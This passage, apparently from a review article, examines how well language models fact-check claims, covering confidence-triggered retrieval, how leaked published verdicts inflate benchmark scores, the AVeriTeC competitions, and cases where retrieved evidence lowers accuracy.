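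With GPT-4o, the method's macro F1 was 0.67 on SciFact, 0.74 on FELMWk and 0.64 on HoVER. It beat the best rival by 3.5 points on both SciFact and FELMWk, and by 8 points on HoVER. The SciFact gain amounts to roughly six or seven claims, so it could be chance. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the method was half a point behind FIRE on SciFact but ahead on the other two. The researchers also gave both methods the same search tool and changed only the signal that triggers it. The new signal again produced higher scores, which is better evidence that the choice of signal matters.

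The paper says that the method avoids unnecessary searches, but it doesn't report how many. The method also adds work, because the model has to write two sets of explanations for every claim before the system can decide whether to answer from memory. Overall, the method could reduce the total work by a lot or a little, or increase it.

The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. But in 10 of the 15, certainty or consistency alone had a lower calibration error, and in nine of those it was consistency. These results contradict the researchers' statement that the combined score nearly always had the lowest error of the four signals they compared. The combined score's error ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, which is high for a signal used to decide whether to check a claim at all.

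### Errors that come with high confidence

A model with a stable false belief can pass both of this method's tests. Suppose a model has learned only the old television licence rule, under which everyone over 75 qualified for a free licence. Asked whether all over-75s can get one today, it assigns a high probability to "true". Its explanations may repeat the old rule whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, so they don't contradict each other. Both scores are then high, and the system gives the outdated answer without searching. It would search only if the model, when told to assume the claim is false, wrote something that conflicted with its other explanations.

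The most informative test would be to count the errors among the claims the system answered from memory, but the paper doesn't report this number.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence shows when it needs to search, using multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-32B answered with and without retrieved documents. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model scored 72.2% from memory and only 2.4 points more with retrieval. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Retrieval helped most on specialist questions, raising the score from 14.8% to 26.0%, but there the AUROC was 0.51, almost no better than chance.

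That confidence measure was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, very similar to the certainty score described above. On 200 of the specialist questions, She and colleagues also asked the model each question five times and measured how often its answers agreed. This did little better, with an AUROC of 0.52, because the model tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

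Newer and larger models had similar problems when She and colleagues asked them to rate their own confidence. The AUROC for Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.87 on the licensing questions to 0.61 on the specialist ones, and GLM-5.1's fell from 0.84 to 0.54. The tests used exam questions with up to ten options rather than claims from fact-checkers, and none used contradictions between opposing explanations. But the results make it doubtful that a confidence threshold set on familiar claims would work on obscure ones. She and colleagues recommend always retrieving documents when nobody has checked the model's calibration on the subject.

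A model's firmness under pressure is no better a guide to its accuracy. *AssertBench* (2025) found that most models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, kept their position more often when they had initially misjudged a fact than when they had judged it correctly.

### What wrong and unsure verdicts do to readers

A model's abstention may harm readers, even though scoring systems often treat it as harmless. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a randomised experiment with 2,159 participants chosen to resemble the US population.

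All participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw a ChatGPT fact-check below each one, some could click to reveal the ChatGPT fact-check, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

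ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had judged the headlines from memory.

| Headlines | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Its coverage was therefore 62.5% and its selective accuracy 84%, but it was right about only 52.5% of all the headlines. Its abstention-friendly accuracy was 90%.

The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a participant believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Participants who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower on average than those who saw none, but the 95% interval ranges from a 10.0-point loss to a 0.9-point gain, so there may have been no effect. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points (12.0 to 24.0), mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

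DeVerna and colleagues then separated the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points (6.9 to 18.7). When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points (1.7 to 16.4) and willingness to share rose by 9.8 points. No other verdicts changed belief significantly, and even the 18 correct "false" verdicts did not clearly make people more sceptical. When ChatGPT correctly called a true headline true, willingness to share it rose by 11.1 points.

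An unsure verdict may reassure readers who expected a fact-checker to reject the headline. ChatGPT's wording may also have contributed, since its unsure answers often said that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The result for unsure verdicts on false headlines also comes from only two headlines, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis.

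The large advantage of the human fact-checks doesn't show that readers trust people more than software, because the human fact-checks were also always correct, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected responses to them a year after the other responses, and told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but not when it came from a person. A fairer comparison would show readers the same text labelled as coming from either a person or ChatGPT. It would also test a response in which the model says it does not know and explains what evidence is missing.

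## Search results, curated fact-checks and the published verdict

When a model can't judge a claim from memory, it can search for the answer, and sometimes the results include a fact-check that states it. How much retrieval helps depends heavily on how often that happens.

In June 2017, for example, a *New York Times* editorial said that a map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited the shooting of Representative Gabby Giffords. PolitiFact rated this claim False. A search could return three kinds of material about it.

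| Material | Example | What the model still has to do | Exists before anyone checks the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | the map, records about the gunman | work out what it shows about the claim | usually |
| Another outlet's reporting | a story saying that the *Times* had corrected the editorial | decide whether the report settles the claim | sometimes |
| The published fact-check | PolitiFact's article | recognise the right article and copy its verdict | no |

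Verdict leakage occurs when retrieval returns the published fact-check of the claim being tested. This helps someone who asks a chatbot about an old rumour, but in a test it produces correct verdicts without showing that the model can judge a claim.

### Fifteen models and 6,137 claims

DeVerna and colleagues measured how much having the fact-check helps a model. They released their study in November 2025 and published it the following July in the *Findings* of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The main comparison covers 6,137 PolitiFact claims made between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answered "not enough information". All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

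Each model judged the claims with and without curated context, which here means summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. One of the claims was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on farmland owned by Bill Gates, which PolitiFact had rated False. The curated system handled such a claim in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 had already summarised each PolitiFact article in one paragraph. The researchers added the verdict to the end of the summary, in this case "(PolitiFact verdict: False)".
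2. A small model had converted all 24,451 summaries into embeddings.
3. The system converted the query "Facebook posts claimed", followed by the statement, in the same way and found the closest three, six or nine summaries.
4. The model received the claim and those summaries. Its instructions were to use the most relevant ones, or to answer "not enough information" if none was relevant.

The summaries were reliable. Two people compared 100 of them with the original articles. One found them all faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three.

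The table shows macro F1 on the six labels. The last two columns give results with six summaries per claim, though three or nine gave similar results for most models.

| Model | Memory only | Own web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
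| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

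From memory, the ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Always answering "False", the most common label, would have scored about 0.08.

Reasoning made little difference. DeVerna and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same company. Scores rose by 0.12 for o1, 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for o3-mini, but fell by 0.03 for Gemini's reasoning model. The published average gain of 0.06 covers only the three models that improved, and the average across all four is 0.04. Even o1, the best model without retrieval, gave the exact label only 42% of the time.

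Web search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 replies, and the reasoning version never did. DeVerna and colleagues think Gemini had trouble retrieving useful sources. The results are therefore weak evidence of how those models would perform with a working search.

### What the 233% gain means

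The study's best-known figure is an average improvement of 233% from curated context, which DeVerna and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the 2026 version. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, describes it as an improvement in accuracy, but the underlying measure is macro F1:

percentage gain = (macro F1 with summaries − macro F1 without them) ÷ macro F1 without them

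Percentage gains look largest for models that started very low, because the gain is divided by the starting score. Llama 3.2 11B improved the most, by 351%, rising from 0.15 to 0.66 with nine summaries, but it was still far behind most of the others. GPT-4o gained 242% and ended at 0.90. With search already on, GPT-4o gained only 21% but reached the highest score in the study.

The average also gives some models more weight than others, because the nine ordinary models each appear three times in its 35 comparisons, once for each number of summaries. Counting every set-up once, with six summaries, lowers the average to about 211%. In the same 17 set-ups, mean macro F1 rises from 0.30 to 0.83, an increase of about 175%. The improvement is very large by any of these calculations, but the 233% figure mainly reflects how badly the models did without help.

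### Finding the answer and copying it

The matching summary, which ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, was among the top three for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%. A model could therefore score very well by picking out the summary about the claim and repeating its verdict, without weighing any evidence.

The scores by label suggest that models did this. Human fact-checkers agree least on Half True, yet GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached an F1 of 0.97 on that label. The model correctly labelled 93% to 98% of claims in every category except Pants on Fire. Two professional organisations working separately would probably agree on only 65 to 75% of claims, so these scores are hard to explain as independent judgement.

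Pants on Fire was the exception, at 64%. GPT-4o probably labeled most of the rest False, given the number of wrong "False" verdicts. The matching summary was missing more often for these claims, and without it the model had no evidence that PolitiFact's editors had found a claim ridiculous.

Models did not always copy the answer when it was in the prompt. GPT-4o without search was right on 86% of claims when given six summaries, although the prompt contained the answer for 98%. Some of the shortfall probably came from abstention, which counts as an error. Across the curated tests, models abstained on about 10% of claims, but only 3% of claims lacked the matching summary, so at least seven in ten abstentions came when the answer was available.

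Leakage also affects the web-search results, because PolitiFact's articles are public. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its replies, and GPT-4o mini in 44%. The models may have found the article more often than this, since they can read a page without linking to it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain from search this could explain. Suppose that a model was right every time it linked to the matching article. Its accuracy on the remaining claims would then be:

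GPT-4o: (77% − 46%) ÷ 54% ≈ 57%

GPT-4o mini: (61% − 44%) ÷ 56% ≈ 30%

Both models were 27% accurate from memory, so copied verdicts could account for nearly all of GPT-4o mini's improvement. GPT-4o scored well above 27% even when it didn't link to the matching article. It may have judged other evidence well or used fact-checks that it didn't link to. Both models cited fact-checking sites more than any other type of source, and Snopes and FactCheck.org were among the top ten.

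NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, classed nearly 99% of the cited sources as "generally credible". The sources also leaned left, as measured by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers can't tell whether the lean comes from the models, the search tools or the supply of reliable sources.

### The case for curated context

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation of language models is access to the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. They recommend that developers build search systems that prioritize high-quality fact-checks.

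There is a good case for this as practical advice. Rumours can recur for years, and a tool that reliably matched new posts to old fact-checks would save people from checking the same claims again. Ordinary search doesn't do this reliably. The fact-checks were on the web as well as in the curated collection, but GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.76 with search alone and 0.90 with summaries alone. The difference was larger for GPT-4o mini, and adding search to the summaries lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.81. Finding the right article among 24,451 is also an achievement, even if using it is easy.

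But the test made that search easier than it would be in practice, because the query contained PolitiFact's own wording of the claim and the summary came from the article about that claim. A reader might word the claim differently, leave out the speaker or ask about a slightly different version. A system that found the old fact-check might then copy a verdict that no longer applied.

The broader conclusion about reasoning has weaker support. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 even though its prompt nearly always contained the right answer, so having the answer wasn't enough for a small model. The experiment shows that larger models can use a conclusion someone else has reached, but not that they could have reached it from the same evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have helped, but a fact-checker's summary usually makes the conclusion obvious anyway. A better test would give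 the models only the documents the fact-checker had consulted.

The 0.90 is therefore not a useful estimate of how well the model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. The collection would contain no matching article, so the system would return the nearest ones, each with a verdict on a different claim. Some might contain relevant facts. The model would have to use those facts, ignore the verdicts and abstain if the facts weren't sufficient.

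DeVerna and colleagues have a little evidence about that last step, from the claims whose matching summary didn't appear among the results. They counted abstention as the correct response to these claims, but the models often gave a verdict anyway, and many of their abstentions were on claims for which they did have the summary. They don't report how often the verdicts given without the matching summary were right. The researchers could measure this on a much larger scale by deleting each claim's own fact-check from the collection before testing the models on that claim.

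### Searches that leave out the fact-check

Other researchers have blocked fact-checking sites to simulate judging a claim that has not yet been fact-checked. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, used two models. The main model analyses the claim and writes a search request. A second model, which has web access but never receives the original claim, summarises the results and sends them back. The main model can search any number of times before answering true or false.

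They tested this on 588 claims from LIAR-New, the PolitiFact collection by Pelrine and colleagues, and ran each test five times. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.589 from memory. With DuckDuckGo search, it scored 0.703 when PolitiFact was allowed and 0.669 when it was blocked. About 70% of the gain therefore remained without PolitiFact, even though it was by far the most used source when available. GPT-3.5 scored 0.593 from memory and 0.603 with search, whether PolitiFact was allowed or blocked.

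Tian and colleagues conclude that no single source is necessary. The results fit that conclusion, but the margins of error are wide, at 0.077 either way for GPT-4 from memory and 0.065 with PolitiFact blocked. The researchers also blocked only PolitiFact, so the search could still return a fact-check of the same claim by Snopes or a news agency. The version of GPT-4 they tested was trained on data up to December 2023, about a year after the newest claims, so it may have learned some of the verdicts from that data.

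With PolitiFact blocked, GPT-4's score also fell as the number of search results decreased, from 0.669 with ten to 0.647 with five and 0.637 with two. This is consistent with the useful information being scattered over several pages rather than in one article.

Another of their experiments shows that quality control alone isn't enough. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.50 when it searched a copy of English Wikipedia, compared with 0.603 when it searched the open web without PolitiFact. Wikipedia has editors and sourcing rules, but it seldom covers the statements that PolitiFact checks. The curated collection in the 15-model study worked because it contained articles about the test claims.

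Search also made no difference for claims that were clear from their text alone. It helped most when judging a claim required written evidence missing from its text, such as a document. Tian and colleagues ran this analysis with PolitiFact available, so the missing context may often have come from PolitiFact's own fact-check.

Search helped less when the filter was stricter. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, presented at a workshop in April 2025, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues tested Llama models on 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact had checked. They searched the web for each claim and gave the model up to ten short extracts, excluding well-known American fact-checking sites and any extract containing words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk".

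With evidence, Llama 3.3 70B, the best model tested, improved from 0.314 to 0.351 on five labels and from 0.722 to 0.747 on true or false. All the other models improved too, and the difference was statistically significant overall. Unlike in most of the tests described so far, the prompt included one worked example for each label.

The claim about Palin's map comes from this study and shows how hard it is to remove every conclusion from the search results. The filter removed PolitiFact's article, but the search still returned a news extract saying that the *Times* had corrected the statement. Llama cited the correction and correctly answered False. That extract was published two months after the editorial, and two others dated from 2020 and 2022, so someone checking the claim on the day it appeared would have had none of them.

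The table lists these results alongside those from Quelle and Bovet's filtered search. Scores aren't comparable across rows, but the gain within each row gives an idea of what retrieval added.

| Study and model | Measure | Fact-checks blocked | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quelle and Bovet, GPT-4 | true/false accuracy | PolitiFact | 0.752 | 0.782 |
| Tian and colleagues, GPT-4 | true/false macro F1 | PolitiFact | 0.589 | 0.669 |
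| Sahitaj and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | true/false macro F1 | major American sites and telltale extracts | 0.722 | 0.747 |
| Sahitaj and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | five-label macro F1 | major American sites and telltale extracts | 0.314 | 0.351 |
| DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | six-label macro F1 | none | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with summaries | six-label macro F1 | none, and the verdict supplied | 0.26 | 0.90 |

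The gains range from 0.025 to 0.08 when at least PolitiFact is blocked, and are 0.50 or more when fact-checks are available. The models, search tools and labels also differ, so leaked verdicts may not explain the whole gap. For example, GPT-4o's built-in search gave it access to far more than the ten extracts that Llama received. Blocking can also remove too much, because a fact-checker's article on an older, related claim is legitimate evidence about a new one. The best test would be to run the same current model on the same claims with and without the filter. Tian and colleagues did this on a small scale, but with models that are now old.

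### Three years of AVeriTeC competitions

The AVeriTeC shared tasks are public competitions that test the whole fact-checking process, from finding evidence to choosing a verdict. For each claim, the organisers provide a "knowledge store", a large set of web pages that includes the annotators' evidence and many irrelevant pages. A system gets credit only if its verdict is correct and its evidence is close enough to what the annotators found.

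| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | text | text | text with images |
| Test claims | about 2,200 | 1,000 | 352 |
| Models allowed | any | open models on one GPU, about a minute per claim | any |
| Evidence required | a word-matching score of 0.25 | more than half of the reference facts | a score of 0.3 for reference evidence found |
| Baseline score | 11% | 20.2% | 11.4% |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.2% | 54.5% |

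The winner in 2024 used GPT-4o. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the knowledge store contained human fact-checks of some of the claims being tested. To avoid this verdict leakage, the organisers had tried to include only pages that existed before each claim was made. They later released a cleaned store but didn't say how many claims were affected, so the 63% may be too high by an unknown amount.

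The automatic evidence score was also unreliable. It had almost no correlation with people's ratings of a sample of the retrieved evidence. One set of evidence scored well because its wording was similar to that of the annotators' evidence, even though its figures contradicted theirs.

For 2025, the organisers replaced the word-matching score with Ev2R, in which a language model checks how many of the reference facts the retrieved evidence covers. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, found that Ev2R agreed better with human ratings of coverage, though the correlation was only about 0.4.

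Newer claims and stricter scoring were probably responsible for much of the fall in the winning score from 63% to 33%. Results from the Czech team CTU AIC, which entered both years, suggest that the limit on model size can't easily explain the whole drop. Its 2024 system used GPT-4o and scored 50%. In 2025 it won with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model. When the organisers put GPT-4o into the 2025 system, the score fell to 26.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers hadn't adapted the system to GPT-4o, and the team had changed other parts of it since 2024.

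Akhtar and colleagues also show how much the knowledge store helps. They compared four ways of searching for evidence on the same 20 claims and counted how often the search found everything needed:

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by the annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build the store | 19 of 20 |

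The last two rows rely on people who had read the fact-check and knew what to look for. A person or chatbot investigating a new claim doesn't have that advantage. The sample is tiny, but the difference between 6 and 19 is too large to be chance. Scores based on these stores therefore probably overstate how well the same systems would do on the open web with a claim that hasn't been fact-checked.

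The 2026 competition used claims that combine text and images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger defence against leakage, which excluded fact-checking websites from the search-based text evidence and required pages to be older than the claim. The date limit alone would still allow an earlier fact-check of the same rumour, and excluding fact-checking sites alone would allow later news stories that repeat the verdict.

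All six teams beat the baseline. HUMANE won with 54.5%, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ADA-AGGR followed with 53.7%, using Gemini 3 Pro. HUMANE had also downloaded many of the pages again because the organisers' software had missed their text. This gave it 24% more text about the claims, which may have helped it as much as its choice of model.

These rules can't remove what a model learned in training, so Cao and colleagues compared claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. HUMANE scored 53% on the 330 older claims and 73% on the 22 newer ones, and four of the other five teams also did better on the newer claims. These results give no sign that the systems relied on remembered verdicts, but 22 claims are too few to rule it out. The organisers suggest that scores were higher on the newer claims because evidence about recent events is easier to find.

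In all three competitions, systems did reasonably well on claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and very badly when the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. In 2024 the winner scored 73% on refuted claims but only 12% on those labelled "not enough evidence". In 2025 no system scored above 10% on either inconclusive label. In 2026 HUMANE scored zero on the roughly 21 "not enough evidence" claims. Some teams had stopped their systems from using the inconclusive labels, because models chose them too often and most of the test claims were refuted. That improves a competition score but makes the system give a definite verdict when the evidence doesn't justify one.

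## When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

A model that judges a claim correctly from memory may get it wrong after reading retrieved documents. In the largest recent example, Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, lost more than half of its correct verdicts when its evidence came from a simple keyword search.

### The same claims with good, bad and no evidence

Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. Claude judged each claim without evidence, then with three passages retrieved by TF-IDF (a word-matching method similar to BM25), and then with gold evidence, using the same prompt each time. They also tested a system in which Claude read the retrieved passages, then either gave a verdict or asked for a second search, which returned eight passages. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

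| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Keyword search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Keyword search, with an optional second search | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, the keyword search reduced Claude's correct verdicts by 27, a drop far too large to be chance. Gold evidence increased them by only four. Even if it corrected four verdicts and spoiled none, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the experiment doesn't establish that gold evidence helped. The optional second search recovered six of the 27 verdicts lost on AVeriTeC and none of the five lost on ClimateCheck.

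A similar test of two Llama 3.1 models used larger samples from four datasets and passages retrieved with BM25. The table shows accuracy with the claim alone and with the passages added.

| Dataset | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0% → 52.6% | 64.0% → 70.8% |
| SciFact | 46.0% → 46.3% | 47.0% → 47.3% |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0% → 42.9% | 24.0% → 44.2% |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6% → 28.2% | 53.9% → 34.5% |

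Retrieval improved Llama's verdicts on AVeriTeC but made Claude's much worse. Llama 70B gained a lot on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims paired with Wikipedia passages, mostly because it did so poorly without evidence, when it called more than 85% of the claims refuted.

Llama's fall on ClimateCheck left both models well behind a classifier trained only on the wording of claims. But the published figures for Llama 70B are inconsistent. The main results give it a macro F1 of 0.32 with retrieved passages, while its scores on the three labels average 0.50. If 0.50 is correct, retrieval raised its macro F1 from the closed-book 0.45. Llama 8B's score fell according to both sets of figures.

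Some verdicts scored as wrong in these tests may not be mistakes by the model. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 wrong verdicts from across the four datasets and had two judges sort them into mistakes by the model, mistakes in the reference verdict, and cases that depend on interpretation. Both judges put 38% of the sample in the last two categories. They agreed on 72% of cases, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. The judges were themselves language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Opus was helping to decide whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. The researchers conclude that label noise alone could explain differences of less than about five points. The gap between closed-book and gold evidence is within that range on ClimateCheck (one claim) and slightly above it on AVeriTeC, but the loss of 27 verdicts is too large for label noise alone to explain.

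### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

Usmanova and colleagues argue that retrieval, rather than the model's reasoning ability, must be the bottleneck on AVeriTeC, because the 49-point gap between keyword search and gold evidence appeared with the same model.

Most of the 31-claim gap between gold and retrieved evidence comes from retrieved documents making Claude's verdicts worse, since Claude could recover 27 of those claims by judging from memory alone. One remedy is a search that finds better documents, and another is a model that recognises a useless document and falls back on what it knows. Although both conditions use the same model, the gap may still reflect the model's poor judgement, because bad evidence tests a skill that gold evidence doesn't.

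The prompt may also have instructed Claude not to rely on memory. Under the version published for the Llama models, the model judges how the evidence bears on the claim and answers "supports" only if the evidence directly confirms it. Claude's prompt was probably similar. A model that follows such a prompt and receives three passages about something else is correct to answer "not enough information", but the scoring counts that answer as wrong whenever the annotators found evidence elsewhere. For example, in one of the sampled errors, a social-media post said that the ice caps were disappearing fast, the search returned a document about sea-surface temperature, and the model answered "not enough information". The judges classed this as a genuine model error.

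Usmanova and colleagues don't report which labels Claude chose, but a rough calculation can test this explanation. The keyword search found about 13% of the annotated evidence on AVeriTeC and 8% on ClimateCheck. "Not enough information" is the reference verdict for perhaps a tenth of AVeriTeC claims and, judging by the published label proportions, about 44% of ClimateCheck claims. Suppose that Claude matched its gold-evidence accuracy whenever the search succeeded and answered "not enough information" whenever it failed:

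AVeriTeC: 0.13 × 87% + 0.87 × 10% ≈ 20%

ClimateCheck: 0.08 × 71% + 0.92 × 44% ≈ 46%

The actual scores were 38% and 60%. Claude did better than a model that always abstained on bad evidence, so it must sometimes have used its memory or found something useful in pages that the annotators hadn't marked. But the calculation correctly predicted a much larger fall on AVeriTeC than on ClimateCheck, even though the search was worse on ClimateCheck. Abstention probably explains most of the fall, because there would be no obvious reason for this difference if irrelevant passages had simply confused Claude into wrong verdicts.

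Claude could request a second search but did so on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It gave 33 wrong verdicts, so at least 17 of them came on claims where it had chosen not to search again. A model that finds its evidence insufficient ought to use the search it has been offered. Searching again might have prevented some of these wrong verdicts, whether they were abstentions or definite errors.

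The same explanation could account for Llama 70B's gain on AVeriTeC if Llama followed the instruction less strictly and kept relying on memory. In that case, the model that followed the instruction more closely would score lower.

Instructions can specify how a model should treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's stored knowledge into encyclopedia articles and checks them, instructs its checking model to always label such claims "insufficient" and never "refuted". The researchers found that without this rule, a model mistakes such evidence for evidence against the claim. The rule suits their purpose of separating gaps in the evidence from factual errors, but a chatbot user who asks whether a rumour is true usually wants the model's best answer from any source.

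Errors can also arise after a successful search. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict, using the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the collection held only passages chosen from the annotations, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite reference verdict, even though the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but software that checked its reply for consistency overturned it.

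One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted. But the model then entered "supported" as its verdict, an error that better search would not have fixed. The software found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

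Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when search became harder, with the model having to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or the full archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. Having the model plan questions or choose its own search tools didn't recover the loss. When search was easy, these more elaborate procedures had used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain.

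Retrieval is more clearly the problem when the model knows little to begin with. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a test on biomedical claims, language models that gave only a label scored 0.331 from the claim alone and 0.343 with text retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research. Gold evidence raised the score to 0.648. These models could use good evidence, but the search rarely found any. Its failures did little harm because the models had few correct verdicts to lose. Classifiers in the same study scored higher from the claim alone, at 0.547, and fell to 0.386 with the retrieved text.

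### How often a search has to succeed

These results suggest a simple test of whether retrieval is worthwhile. Suppose that a model has an accuracy of c from memory, g with good evidence and b with bad evidence, and that a search returns good evidence for a share q of the claims. Then:

accuracy with retrieval = q × g + (1 − q) × b

This is higher than c only if:

q > (c − b) ÷ (g − b)

For Claude on AVeriTeC, the break-even point is:

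(81.0 − 38.1) ÷ (87.3 − 38.1) = 42.9 ÷ 49.2 ≈ 87%

Good evidence raised the number of correct verdicts by four and bad evidence lowered it by 27, so searches must succeed about seven times as often as they fail for retrieval to break even. Existing systems fall far short of that ratio. In a small test by Akhtar and colleagues, searching with the claim itself succeeded for only 6 of 20 claims.

The table applies the formula to other results. Its last row is hypothetical and shows what would happen if Claude had learned much less about the claims in training, as might be the case with very recent ones.

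| Model and claims | From memory (c) | Bad evidence (b) | Good evidence (g) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% | 83% |
| Llama 70B, AVeriTeC | 64.0% | 70.8% | about 85% | always pays |
| Language models, biomedical claims | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 | always pays |
| Claude with less knowledge (imaginary) | 50.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% | 24% |

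The more accurately a model judges claims from memory, the better the search has to be to improve its verdicts. A search tool that helped an older model can therefore make its successor less accurate on the same claims. Even if a tool hurts accuracy on old, well-documented claims, it may still be useful for new ones.

The calculation assumes that evidence is either good or bad, although real search results are often partly useful. It also uses Claude's accuracy with keyword search as its accuracy with bad evidence, but the keyword search must occasionally have found good evidence. If it did so for 13% of claims, Claude's accuracy on the rest was about 31%, and the break-even point rises to 89%.

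A more serious assumption is that searches succeed equally often on claims the model knows and claims it doesn't. Well-documented facts are easier to remember and to find. If searches mostly succeed where the model was already right, retrieval needs an even higher success rate to improve accuracy. The formula also counts an abstention as no better than a wrong verdict, and it applies only if the system searches for every claim. A system that searches only when its confidence is low could do better, if its confidence reliably indicates whether it is right.

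The break-even point is also imprecise because the sample is small. It would be 82% if gold evidence had produced two more correct verdicts, and 93% if it had produced two fewer.

### Search on legal claims, generated news and Reddit posts

Live web searches, like keyword searches, can return irrelevant documents. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o on everyday statements about American law, such as that the Supreme Court banned school prayer. A language model wrote these claims from expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases. GPT-4o had to judge each claim supported, refuted or overruled, and name the cases that justified its verdict from a list of all 3,299 in its prompt.

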